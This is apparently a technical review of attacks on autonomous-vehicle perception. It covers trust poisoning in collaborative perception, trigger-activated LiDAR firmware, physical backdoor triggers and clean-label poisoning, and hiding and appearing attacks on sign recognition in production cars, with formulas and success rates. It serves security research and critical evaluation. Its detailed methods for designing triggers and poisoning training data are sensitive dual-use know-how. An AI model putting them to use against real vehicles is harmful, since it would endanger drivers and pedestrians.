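Some experimental systems let cars share what their sensors detect, so that each car has information about objects hidden from its own sensors. To guard against false reports, these systems compare the reports and give less weight to a car whose reports differ from the others. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that turns this defense against a car that is reporting correctly. The attack uses an object that LiDAR detectors recognize from some directions but miss from others. One design is a hollow structure with parallel panels, which reflect laser pulses from one direction and let them through from another. The victim correctly reports what its detector found, but the other cars report an object there, so the defense gives less weight to the victim's reports.

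A trust score can change quickly without any change to the model. Suppose the system starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a car is honest, and assumes that a disagreement is four times as likely from a dishonest car. After two disagreements, the odds are

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{9}{16}$$

which is a probability of 36 percent. The system's rule for updating trust has not changed, and neither have the parameters of any detector. TrustFlip is therefore evasion by the parameter test, although the lower score may affect the system after the cars have passed the object. Resetting the score would undo the damage.

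In tests on two sets of driving data, the defenses flagged or suppressed the honest car in up to 87.76 percent of scenarios. Losing its reports lowered the group's average precision by up to 6 percentage points, so a defense could often blame the wrong car without making the other cars much worse at detecting objects. The attacker designed the object with full knowledge of the detector and the defense. Liu and colleagues also built full-size prototypes and confirmed that a real LiDAR responds to them as intended. Their proposed remedy reduced the attack's success by 35 to 100 percent by leaving regions that a car's own checks mark as doubtful out of the trust calculation.

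### Malicious code in a LiDAR

An attack that involves tampering long in advance and a trigger is not always poisoning. The malicious code in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* sits inside a LiDAR and does nothing until it receives a signal. Many LiDARs record the two strongest echoes of each pulse, because a pulse that hits the edge of an object may also hit something behind it. The attacker uses this feature to send the code a short key with a handheld light source. The code then adds false points to the sensor's output or removes real ones.

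The person with the light source does not have to aim precisely or synchronize with the scan, as a spoofing attacker does. The signal worked outdoors from about 90 meters away, on a vehicle passing at about 56 km/h, and indoors by reflection from walls and ceilings. The researchers also tested the code on an autonomous military-style vehicle running its normal driving software. Cutting off the LiDAR's data brought the vehicle to an emergency stop, and adding false obstacles made it swerve and abandon its mission. Removing an obstacle from the data caused a collision, even though the vehicle's cameras were working normally. The researchers installed the code in a closed test environment with the manufacturer's support, so the experiment is good evidence of what such code could do, but not of how easily an attacker could install it.

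The attack on the model is evasion because this code changes the data before the model receives them and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It resembles a backdoor, but a backdoor is in the parameters themselves. Replacing the LiDAR would remove the problem, but retraining the model would not. If the vehicle recorded training data while the code was active, however, the false points could poison the next model.

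### Whether intent matters

Vassilev and colleagues define attacks on a model's reliability as "deliberate interference" and do not cover ordinary design flaws. Intent therefore helps determine whether something is an attack. Graffiti that happens to disrupt a car's perception is an accident, and so is a tired worker's wrong label, even if either has the same effect as an attack.

Intent is less useful for telling evasion from poisoning. Someone may put tape on a stop sign only to mislead passing cars, which is evasion, without knowing that one of them is collecting training data. If that car's picture of the sign gets a wrong label, it harms the next model just as a deliberate poison would, and the developer has the same reason to remove it. Poisoning doesn't have to be malicious either. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could alter users' photographs to make them useless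 to anyone who copies them for face recognition. In their test, this lowered a system's accuracy on the protected people from 86 to 8 percent. The method is still data poisoning because the changes are meant to corrupt what the model learns.

A weakness can also come from ordinary training. The developers of the LiDAR detectors in the ATLAS benchmark pasted copies of cars into their training scenes to improve accuracy, which may have made the detectors more likely to mistake false cars for real ones. This is not poisoning, because nobody attacked the training. An attacker who later exploits the weakness with false laser pulses is carrying out evasion. But if an attacker had secretly added the same step to the training code, it would have been poisoning, even if the resulting parameters were identical.

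The finished model may not contain enough information to determine whether an attack was evasion or poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. An investigator would need to know where the training data came from, who labeled it and who changed the code.

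## Backdoors triggered by physical objects

A backdoor attack has two steps. First, an attacker poisons a model's training so that the model links a trigger, such as a yellow sticky note, to a wrong answer. Later, the attacker puts a sticky note on a real stop sign, and the model reads it as a speed limit sign. The model still reads signs without a note correctly, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the attack.

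By the parameter test the attack is poisoning, because the wrong answer depends on parameters that the attacker has already influenced. The sticky note would have little effect on a model with clean training. The second step still resembles evasion, since the model is finished and the attacker changes only what its camera sees.

### A trigger is not an adversarial patch

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. The dishonest trainer adds copies of some training pictures with a trigger $t$ and a wrong label $y_t$. Training then looks for the parameters that minimize

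$$\sum_i L(\theta,\, x_i,\, y_i) \;+\; \sum_j L(\theta,\, x_j + t,\, y_t)$$

The first sum covers the clean pictures and the second covers the poisoned ones. A network can make both small if it learns to recognize the trigger.

The redness classifier from the earlier example labels a sign "stop" if its redness is above 50. Suppose it can also check for a yellow square, with $s = 1$ if there is one and $s = 0$ if not, and poisoned training gives it the rule

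$$\text{"stop" if} \quad \text{redness} - 60\,s > 50$$

The classifier still labels a stop sign with a redness of 80 as a stop sign. Adding a small yellow square lowers the score to 80 − 60 = 20, so the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. Training on clean data would have given the square a weight near zero, so an evasion attacker would still need the white tape.

To make an adversarial patch, an attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has. Almost any recognizable object can serve as a backdoor trigger, because the attacker creates the association that makes it work. Gu and colleagues point out that this freedom to choose the object can make a trigger less noticeable than adversarial stickers.

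Researchers tested three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note, on a detector for US road signs. They pasted the triggers into image files and labeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Altered stop signs read as speed limits | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
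| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Average accuracy on clean signs barely changed, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed the drop.

In a variant of the attack, the yellow square made the poisoned detector assign a random wrong label. The square reduced the accuracy of a cleanly trained detector from 90.0 to 82.0 percent, and that of the poisoned detector from 86.4 to 1.3 percent. This comparison is the best evidence that the learned association, not the sticker itself, caused most of the errors. The team also found three groups of units in the poisoned detector that became active only when the square was present.

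The team tested the backdoor on only one physical stop sign, near its office. They stuck a real sticky note on the sign and photographed it, and the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

### Sunglasses, tape and earrings

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed real objects for both steps. Ten volunteers posed with and without seven kinds of everyday accessory in 3,205 pictures. The team labeled some of the pictures containing an accessory with the name of a chosen target person, and used them to adapt three existing face recognition networks.

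The table shows the results when a quarter of the training pictures were poisoned. The first number in each cell is how often the model gave the target label to test photographs with the accessory, and the second is its accuracy on clean photographs. Models without a backdoor were 99 to 100 percent accurate.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored dots | 100% / 98% | 96% / 90% | 98% / 90% |
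| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 95% / 92% | 99% / 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 95% / 93% | 99% / 90% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 81% / 94% | 95% / 97% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 98% / 94% | 99% / 100% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 85% / 63% | 58% / 89% |

The paper describes the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true of the sunglasses. But the dots and tattoos lowered the clean accuracy of DenseNet and ResNet50 by 7 to 10 percentage points, enough for a careful developer to notice.

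Earrings failed as triggers because people wear them at the edge of the face, and face recognition networks rely mostly on the middle. Digitally moving the earrings onto the face raised the attack's success rate on VGG16 from 69 to 99 percent, while moving the sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99 to 81 percent.

An attacker may not be able to poison pictures of everyone in the training set. To test this, the team combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and poisoned only the volunteers' pictures. A quarter of these pictures showed the accessory and were labeled with a public figure's name. The attack still succeeded in at least 97 percent of cases with four of the six remaining accessories, but its success rate fell to 85 percent with the dots and 68 percent with the tape.

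An attacker may not need to photograph anyone to poison the training data. Models trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to the real objects.

### Why a fixed trigger fails when the camera moves

Many early backdoors used a trigger that looked the same and sat in the same place in every poisoned picture. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small pictures with such a trigger, a three-by-three-pixel square in one corner. The backdoor worked every time when the square was in that corner, but less than half the time after it moved by two or three pixels. Darkening the square also weakened the attack sharply.

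If the trigger always covers the same nine pixels, a network can reduce its training loss by responding only to those pixels. The loss does not depend on whether the network responds the same way to the same square elsewhere in the image. A real object in front of a moving camera almost never covers exactly the same pixels twice.

The remedy is to vary the trigger during training. Li and colleagues apply a random transformation $T$ to each poisoned picture, such as flipping it, or shrinking it and adding a border:

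$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\sum_i L(\theta,\, x_i,\, y_i) + \sum_j L\big(\theta,\, T(x_j + t),\, y_t\big)\Big]$$

This resembles expectation over transformation, except that the pattern is fixed and the averaging produces a model that recognizes it from many views.

The table shows how often the corner trigger worked on one network, VGG-19, when the team transformed the test pictures.

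| Test pictures | Fixed trigger in training | Varied trigger in training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Flipped left to right | 1.1% | 100% |
| Shrunk by four pixels, with a random border | 1.6% | 100% |

They also printed a few altered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The model with varied training gave the attacker's label every time, while the one with fixed training did not. They tested too few pictures to establish a reliable success rate, but the result agrees with the digital tests.

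### Cones and mud on the road

A lane detector outputs the positions of the lane boundaries rather than a label, and an attacker can try to shift or bend them. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as a trigger, one upright and one on its side, at a particular place beside the lane. Cones look normal on a road, but the team found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so ordinary roadworks should not set off the backdoor.

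In one backdoor attack on lane detectors, researchers added cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training pictures and redrew a lane boundary in each so that it led the wrong way. They measured error as the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detector's output. With only 20 poisoned pictures, the average error across four detectors was 16 to 25 degrees on pictures with the cones. The same detectors had errors of less than 3 degrees on clean pictures.

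The team also tested the attack on two real vehicles. In one test, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit the trees beside the road. The evidence from these tests consists of pictures and videos of individual cases, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that the cone trigger's effectiveness depends heavily on its position. Their own trigger, BadLANE, imitates mud. Each poisoned picture contains a different scatter of brown pixels at a random place, and a second network adapts the scatter to conditions such as rain and shadow. The table gives results for one detector, LaneATT, after poisoning 10 percent of the training pictures. The attacker aimed to shift all lane boundaries 60 pixels sideways, and each figure is the share of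 lane points that the detector placed within 20 pixels of the false position.

| Test condition | Cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Trigger in another place | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Trigger from another viewpoint | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Sunlight | 51.4% | 92.0% |
| Shadow | 52.4% | 94.1% |
| Rain | 78.6% | 93.8% |

Scores near 50 percent probably mean the attack had almost no effect. On another detector, PolyLaneNet, a simple white patch scored about 53 percent in every condition, including the one used in training. The cone trigger is therefore weaker away from its original position than the table suggests.

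Mud may have worked better than cones only because the cones always stood in the same place in training. To separate the effect of the material from that of variation, the team trained LaneATT with a square brown patch in a fixed position. Across changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size, the fixed patch averaged 71.3 percent, compared with 92.3 percent for brown pixels in varied shapes and places. Since both triggers were the same color, the difference came from the variation in training.

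In the physical test, a small robot car drove along a straight indoor lane at 1 km/h, and a run counted as a success if the car left its lane. With the poisoned detector, the car left its lane in 5 to 10 percent of runs on a clean road, 90 to 95 percent with stickers of mud on the road, and 75 to 85 percent with dirt on the lens. Each figure comes from 20 runs. All the runs used the poisoned detector, so the test doesn't show how often a car with a cleanly trained detector would have left its lane with the same dirt on the lens.

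The cone trigger rarely appears by chance, but the attacker has to place the cones precisely. Mud works in many forms, but this means real mud could set off the backdoor during the developer's own test drives.

### Poisoned samples with correct labels

A person checking the training data could easily spot a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Clean-label backdoors avoid this by using poisoned samples whose labels look correct, and in some versions those samples do not contain the trigger.

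Han and colleagues did this by exploiting the way software shrinks pictures before training. Suppose a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels alters about 6 percent of the large picture but controls all of the small one. Most programs blend several pixels instead, but the same principle applies if some pixels count much more than others. The large picture shows a right turn without cones and is labeled with the correct boundaries. After shrinking, it shows a left turn with cones but is still labeled with the boundaries of a right turn.

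This version produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees on pictures with the cones. The attacker has to know the shrinking method or prepare pictures for each common method. An inspector who looked at the shrunken pictures would see both the cones and the wrong boundaries.

#### Hiding the trigger's features

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does not rely on shrinking. In one example, an employee wants a face recognition system to mistake them for the chief executive whenever they wear a certain pair of sunglasses. The attacker slightly alters some of the training photographs of the executive, which still show the executive without sunglasses and are labelled with the right name.

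The most successful of the three methods that the team compared, gradient matching, chooses the changes $\delta$ that minimize

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{poison}}(\delta),\; \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{goal}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{poison}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the altered photographs of the executive. $L_{\text{goal}}$ is the loss for labeling the employee in sunglasses as the executive, and it falls as the attack nears success. If the gradients of the two losses point the same way, their cosine is 1 and the expression is zero. In that case, every training step that helps the model fit the altered photographs also moves it toward the attacker's goal.

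The attacker knew the network's architecture but did not control its training. When the attacker changed 5 to 10 percent of the target person's photographs by up to 16 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 255), the sunglasses worked in 85 to 100 percent of test photographs, depending on the pair of people. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed above 99 percent. When the changes were limited to 8 per pixel, which makes them harder to see, success ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

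The attack's success also depended on the object. A tennis ball placed next to a cat, without covering any of it, made an animal classifier give the attacker's label in only 5 to 36 percent of pictures, even with the larger changes. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses work better because they hide the eyes and nose, which the network would otherwise use to identify the person.

These attacks are only partly physical, because the sunglasses are a real object but the training photographs are edited digitally. The team also tried a version without editing, in which the target person wears the sunglasses in some training photographs. It failed completely for four of five pairs, probably because the network could already identify the person without using the sunglasses.

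For the fifth pair, this simple version succeeded in up to 81.5 percent of cases. But the model made the same mistake 26 percent of the time even when its training data contained no photographs of sunglasses. The researchers think this may be because the target person's ordinary glasses resemble the sunglasses. A backdoor can therefore build on a bias already in the data. They also report that other objects or people accidentally set off the backdoor, so an attack aimed at one employee could be discovered through someone else.

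### Triggers for LiDAR detectors

A trigger for LiDAR has to produce a recognizable group of points from different distances and directions. *MOBA* (2025) criticizes earlier physical triggers as hand-placed clusters that return too few points to be reliable. It designs its trigger using a model of how strongly a material reflects laser light from different angles. *BadFusion* (2024) targets systems that combine LiDAR with a camera, and changes their three-dimensional detections by putting a trigger pattern in the camera image instead of the LiDAR data.

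Parsons and Li (2026) say in *Mirage* that both of these attacks require false annotations. Their own attack attaches a cluster of 250 points to cars in a small share of the training scenes without changing the annotations. Because these cars are still correctly labeled "car", the detector learns to associate the cluster with cars. Later, placing the cluster on a pedestrian or cyclist leads the detector to report a car. With 0.5 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack made the PointPillars detector misclassify its targets 73 percent of the time, while performance on clean scenes stayed close to normal.

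To design the cluster, Parsons and Li fill a small sphere with random points, then move them step by step to raise a surrogate detector's confidence score for a car. An evasion attacker would use the same kind of search, so some of the effect might transfer to a detector with clean training. In that case, the cluster is partly an adversarial patch and only partly a trigger. Showing the trigger to an unpoisoned model would separate the two effects, as in the *BadNets* experiment with the yellow square.

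Parsons and Li describe the cluster as physically plausible but leave open whether the attack is practical. They added the points to recorded scenes with software. A real object returns fewer points as it gets farther away, because the laser's beams spread out. One that returned 250 points at 10 meters would return about 62 at 20 meters, and the detector would have to recognize it at both distances.

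### Triggers that are already in the data

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for possible triggers in public collections of pictures. Many pictures contain several objects, such as a desk and a pencil. An attacker who relabels every picture of a desk with a pencil as "chair" makes the pencil a trigger without taking or editing any pictures.

The researchers treat a dataset as a network of objects, with a link between any two that appear in the same picture. The strength of a link is the number of pictures the two objects share. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects, so it can affect many classes with enough examples of each. For example, jeans appear with skateboards, guitars, scarves and motorcycles in the Open Images collection.

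The affected objects should rarely appear together. Suppose jeans are the trigger, and many pictures contain both a guitar and a scarf. When the attacker relabels pictures that contain both jeans and a guitar, some of them will also contain a scarf, and the model may link the scarf to the wrong label as well. The method therefore looks for the largest group of objects that all appear with the trigger but seldom with one another.

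The researchers built the method so that others wouldn't have to photograph objects themselves, and they report that the resulting models behave much like those with purpose-made triggers. The objects appear together naturally, but the backdoor is still artificial because someone has to change the labels. A misleading link that a model learned from unaltered labels would be an ordinary bias.

This matters for security because an annotator may control the labels but not the pictures. A dishonest annotator could choose an object that already appears in the company's recordings, relabel the pictures that show it, and later place the same object in front of a camera.

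### How much poison, and how would it get in?

The experiments required very different amounts of poisoned data.

| Study | Trigger | Poisoned share | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Bright pixels on handwritten digits | 10% | Over 99% of pictures |
| Wenger and colleagues | Six face accessories | 25% | 81–100% of photographs |
| Han and colleagues | Traffic cones | 0.55% | Direction off by 16–25 degrees |
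| Zhang and colleagues | Mud | 1% | 67–88% of lane points |
| Dao and colleagues | Sunglasses, clean-label | 10% of the target's photographs | 98–100% of photographs |
| Parsons and Li | LiDAR points, clean-label | 0.5% | 73% of targets |

These shares are not directly comparable. Dao and colleagues report theirs as a percentage of the target person's photographs, so with ten equally large classes, their 10 percent would be 1 percent of the whole set. The high share for face accessories also reflects a small dataset. With about 428 clean training photographs, a poisoned share of 25 percent is about 143 poisoned ones. Han and colleagues needed only 20, about a seventh as many, although their share was about one forty-fifth as large.

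It is unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned pictures matters more in a very large training set. Han and colleagues poisoned 20 of 3,626 pictures, or 0.55 percent. If the share had to stay the same, an attacker would need about 5,500 poisoned pictures in a set of a million. The taped sign in the earlier example contributed two or three pictures, so at that rate the attacker would have to tape about 2,200 signs. Far fewer pictures might be enough if the network recognizes the trigger and every picture with it has the same wrong label.

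Researchers disagree about who could supply the pictures. Han and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars commonly pay outside firms to annotate their data, and a dishonest firm could plant false labels. Parsons and Li consider this unrealistic. They argue that reviews of outside annotations would catch such inconsistencies, and that companies that annotate their own recordings control the process tightly. They conclude that a realistic attacker can change the scenes but not the labels.

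Neither paper audits a company's data supply, so both positions are assumptions. Reviews would probably catch a stop sign labeled as a speed limit, but they might miss a slightly shifted lane boundary in 20 of several thousand pictures. An attacker limited to changing scenes has a harder task than Parsons and Li's result alone suggests. Wearing sunglasses in correctly labeled photographs mostly failed in Dao and colleagues' tests, and the LiDAR cluster has worked only when software added the points.

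An attacker who supplies a finished model avoids these obstacles, because they control all of the training and can poison as much data as they like. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their poisoned US sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, causing scattered errors instead of one chosen answer. The yellow square lowered accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 percent, compared with a drop from 72.7 to 70.2 percent for a detector whose original training was clean. When the attacker strengthened the trigger's internal signal twentyfold before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent with the square and 68.3 percent on clean signs.

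An outsider who can only place objects beside a road could also try an evasion attack, which does not depend on which pictures a company trains on. A backdoor makes more sense for an annotator, a data supplier or a model distributor, who already has access to the training process and can choose a trigger that looks harmless on the road.

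## Whether attacks on models succeed against whole vehicles

Researchers usually test an attack on a road sign by running a model on their own computer and counting the frames it gets wrong. In a car, the same error has to pass through tracking and planning, and often a comparison with other sensors, before it affects the driving. A 2025 survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, also titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), follows errors through this whole chain and warns that an attack that succeeds against one component may not harm the system.

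One of its cases is a LiDAR attack that makes a car brake for a vehicle that isn't there. Spoofing an object directly in front of the car, within 5 meters, remains difficult against modern sensors and detectors, but a phantom farther away may work if it moves and appears in frame after frame. The tracker then follows it as a vehicle, the prediction software projects its course into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision. Later stages can thus strengthen an attack as well as filter it out. Experts worked out these attack paths by hand from published results, so the paths show how an attack could cause braking, but not how often it would.

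### Three published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four commercial cars. The attacks targeted traffic sign recognition, the camera system that shows the driver a stop sign ahead or the current speed limit. The team does not identify the four cars, but says they are among five models from 2023 and 2024, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai.

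The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred to unfamiliar models in physical tests: the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 stickers and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with help from the original researchers. The team then generated patterns for each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize speed limits, so there were five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations across the three attacks and two surrogates.

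In each run, the team drove a car past the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in bright daylight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The car started about 50 meters away, too far to detect the sign. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The team tested each combination three times. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

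| Car | Sign | Attack combinations that worked | Car stored signs after they disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two successes in 30 is 6.67 percent, while the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent. The successful patterns were RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5, and both worked in all three runs. Published transfer rates predicted these results poorly. RP2 succeeded against one car despite having the lowest rate, 18.9 percent. FTE had the highest, 89.8 percent, but failed against every car tested, although its original paper had reported success against an unnamed production car.

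Part of the gap arises because earlier studies mostly counted the frames in which a model missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drive-pasts. Three runs are also too few to establish the success rate of any one combination, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. But 28 such attacks would be very unlikely to all fail every run.

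The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because the team added up the sales of all five brands and assumed that a brand's other cars respond in the same way, although it tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues investigated why attacks that worked on models failed on cars. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded in every run as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. An ordinary tracker drops an object after about three seconds without detecting it. In what the team calls spatial memorization, these three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, however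 long that took.

Spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder. If the camera detects a stop sign once during the approach, the car stores it, and failing to detect it in later frames doesn't matter. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once, because the car also stores false signs.

The results in the table suggest that memory is only part of the explanation. C1 resisted all six attacks without storing signs, while C2, which did store them, was the only car on which any attack succeeded. C1's detector may respond differently from the surrogates. The scoring could also have helped C1, because an attack presumably counted as failed if the stop sign appeared on the display at any time before the car reached it, whether or not the car stored the sign.

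### Ten moments at 90 percent

Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. For a car that stores signs, the chances that the attack succeeds over the whole drive-past are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

The table gives the results for ten moments.

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack, whole drive-past | Appearing attack, whole drive-past |
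|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

A hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time gets past such a car on only about one drive in three, while an appearing attack that works just 10 percent of the time succeeds on most drives.

The moments in a real approach are not independent, because the same print hangs in the same light throughout. Suppose the light suits the pattern on eight drives out of ten, and the pattern works at 99 percent of moments on those drives and 54 percent on the other two. The average is still 90 percent, but the hiding attack succeeds on 72 percent of drives, instead of the 35 percent expected if moments were independent. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, hiding and appearing attacks would succeed equally often, on 90 percent of drives.

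The tests on production cars suggest that an attack's results at different moments of an approach are strongly linked. Each combination of pattern and car either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, so the outcome seems to have depended much more on the match between the two than on chance during the approach.

### An estimate for the whole drive-past

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a metric that researchers can calculate without a production car. They divide the distance $d$ over which a model can detect the sign into $n$ segments and measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each. If a car traveling at speed $v$ needs time $t$ to store a sign, it has $m = d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The estimated success rates for hiding and appearing attacks are

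$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

The exponent spreads the $m$ chances evenly over the $n$ measured segments. A single weak segment can ruin a hiding attack, because the formula multiplies the rates instead of averaging them.

To apply the metric, the team printed the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 meters away. The white-box tests used the model each attack was made for, and the transfer tests used six other models. The last column averages SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

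| Hiding attack | Setting | Average success per frame | Estimated success per drive-past |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | White-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | White-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2 | Transfer | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | Transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | Transfer | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box test, RP2 worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 meters but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 meters, so a car would have detected the sign at that range. Oddly, RP2 and FTE have higher estimates when transferred than in the white-box setting, probably because the transfer figures average six models, and the patterns may have fooled a few of them at almost every distance.

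The estimates depend heavily on the storage time. The memory experiment showed that one second was enough, but not how much less would do. For the white-box RP2 attack at 35 mph, the formula gives a success rate of 20 percent if the car needs a full second and 4 percent if it needs half a second. SysHA also multiplies the segments' rates as if they were independent, so it will be too low when successes and failures come in long runs.

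The same formula suggests that the tests on production cars were unusually hard for hiding attacks. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at 5 mph and about three seconds at 35 mph. If the car has one independent chance to detect the sign each second, an attack that works 90 percent of the time on each chance would hide the sign throughout about 10 percent of the slow drives and 73 percent of the fast ones. Motion blur could weaken the pattern at higher speeds, so the real difference is uncertain. The parking structure's speed limit prevented a faster test.

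An appearing attack can look weaker than a hiding attack when success is measured by frame, but stronger when it is measured by drive-past. SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack by frame, but by drive-past the hiding attack scored 45.1 percent and the appearing attack 87.6 percent. In the transfer setting, the drive-past estimates were 12.4 percent for the hiding attack and 64.2 percent for the appearing attack.

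Attacks that change a sign's label, such as the original RP2 stickers, don't fit either formula. If a car keeps the first label it stores, the attack has to work at the greatest distance. If a later label replaces an earlier one, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues left these attacks to future work.

### DiffSign and its 97 percent

A year later, a team including two of the same researchers reported far more success against production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an appearing attack that makes a poster of something like a ghost or a panda register as a traffic sign.

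DiffSign uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a written description emerges. The attack adjusts the starting noise and one of the model's text inputs to minimize

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d, \qquad L_d = \text{average of } \max(0,\; T - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is the detector's confidence that a candidate box contains the chosen sign, and $T$ is the confidence threshold for reporting one. $L_d$ averages over the boxes that best overlap the poster and falls to zero once all of them reach the threshold. $L_s$ measures how far the picture departs from the description of the disguise, and keeps out obvious clues such as the word "STOP". The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. Resembling a sign was not enough, since without $L_d$ the detector reported the intended sign in less than 1 percent of digital tests.

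The team drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each scenario. It tested a false 5 km/h speed limit on one car and a false "children crossing" sign on the other, with posters in front of the car and to the side. A passenger watched the displays and counted a run as a success when the false sign appeared. The team moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The overall success rate was 97 percent.

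#### Does the asymmetry explain the difference?

The asymmetry makes a figure this high much easier for an appearing attack to reach. If a drive has ten independent moments, an appearing attack with a 30 percent chance of working at each one succeeds on 97 percent of drives. A hiding attack would need a 99.7 percent chance at each moment to match that.

But DiffSign is also a stronger attack than its predecessors. Ma and colleagues compared it with SIB's appearing attack in 1,000 separate digital images, so memory played no part. Averaged over eight detectors, DiffSign produced a false stop sign in 82.7 percent of cases, compared with 17.0 percent for SIB. SIB's average came mostly from the model it was made for, and it succeeded only about 5 percent of the time on the other seven. In the outdoor tests, DiffSign's false speed limit worked in 98 percent of frames on its surrogate, YOLOv5,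 and 84 percent on Faster R-CNN, so it hardly needs memory to succeed.

Nobody has tested an older appearing attack on the cars that DiffSign deceived, or DiffSign on the cars known to have resisted the hiding attacks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the asymmetry. The estimate of 64.2 percent for SIB's transferred appearing attack suggests the older attack might also have done fairly well. Testing both appearing attacks and a hiding attack on the same cars would separate the two explanations.

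Few people would mistake the posters for real signs, as the attack intends. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign of the relevant type, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary sign. Only 41 percent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many of the posters would still look odd beside a road.

#### A symbol on the display or a foot on the brake

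In both studies of production cars, success meant a wrong or missing symbol on a display. Neither study shows that a car braked or ran a stop sign. Ma and colleagues tested emergency stops only in a driving simulator, where DiffSign stopped the car in all ten runs and the earlier attacks stopped it in none.

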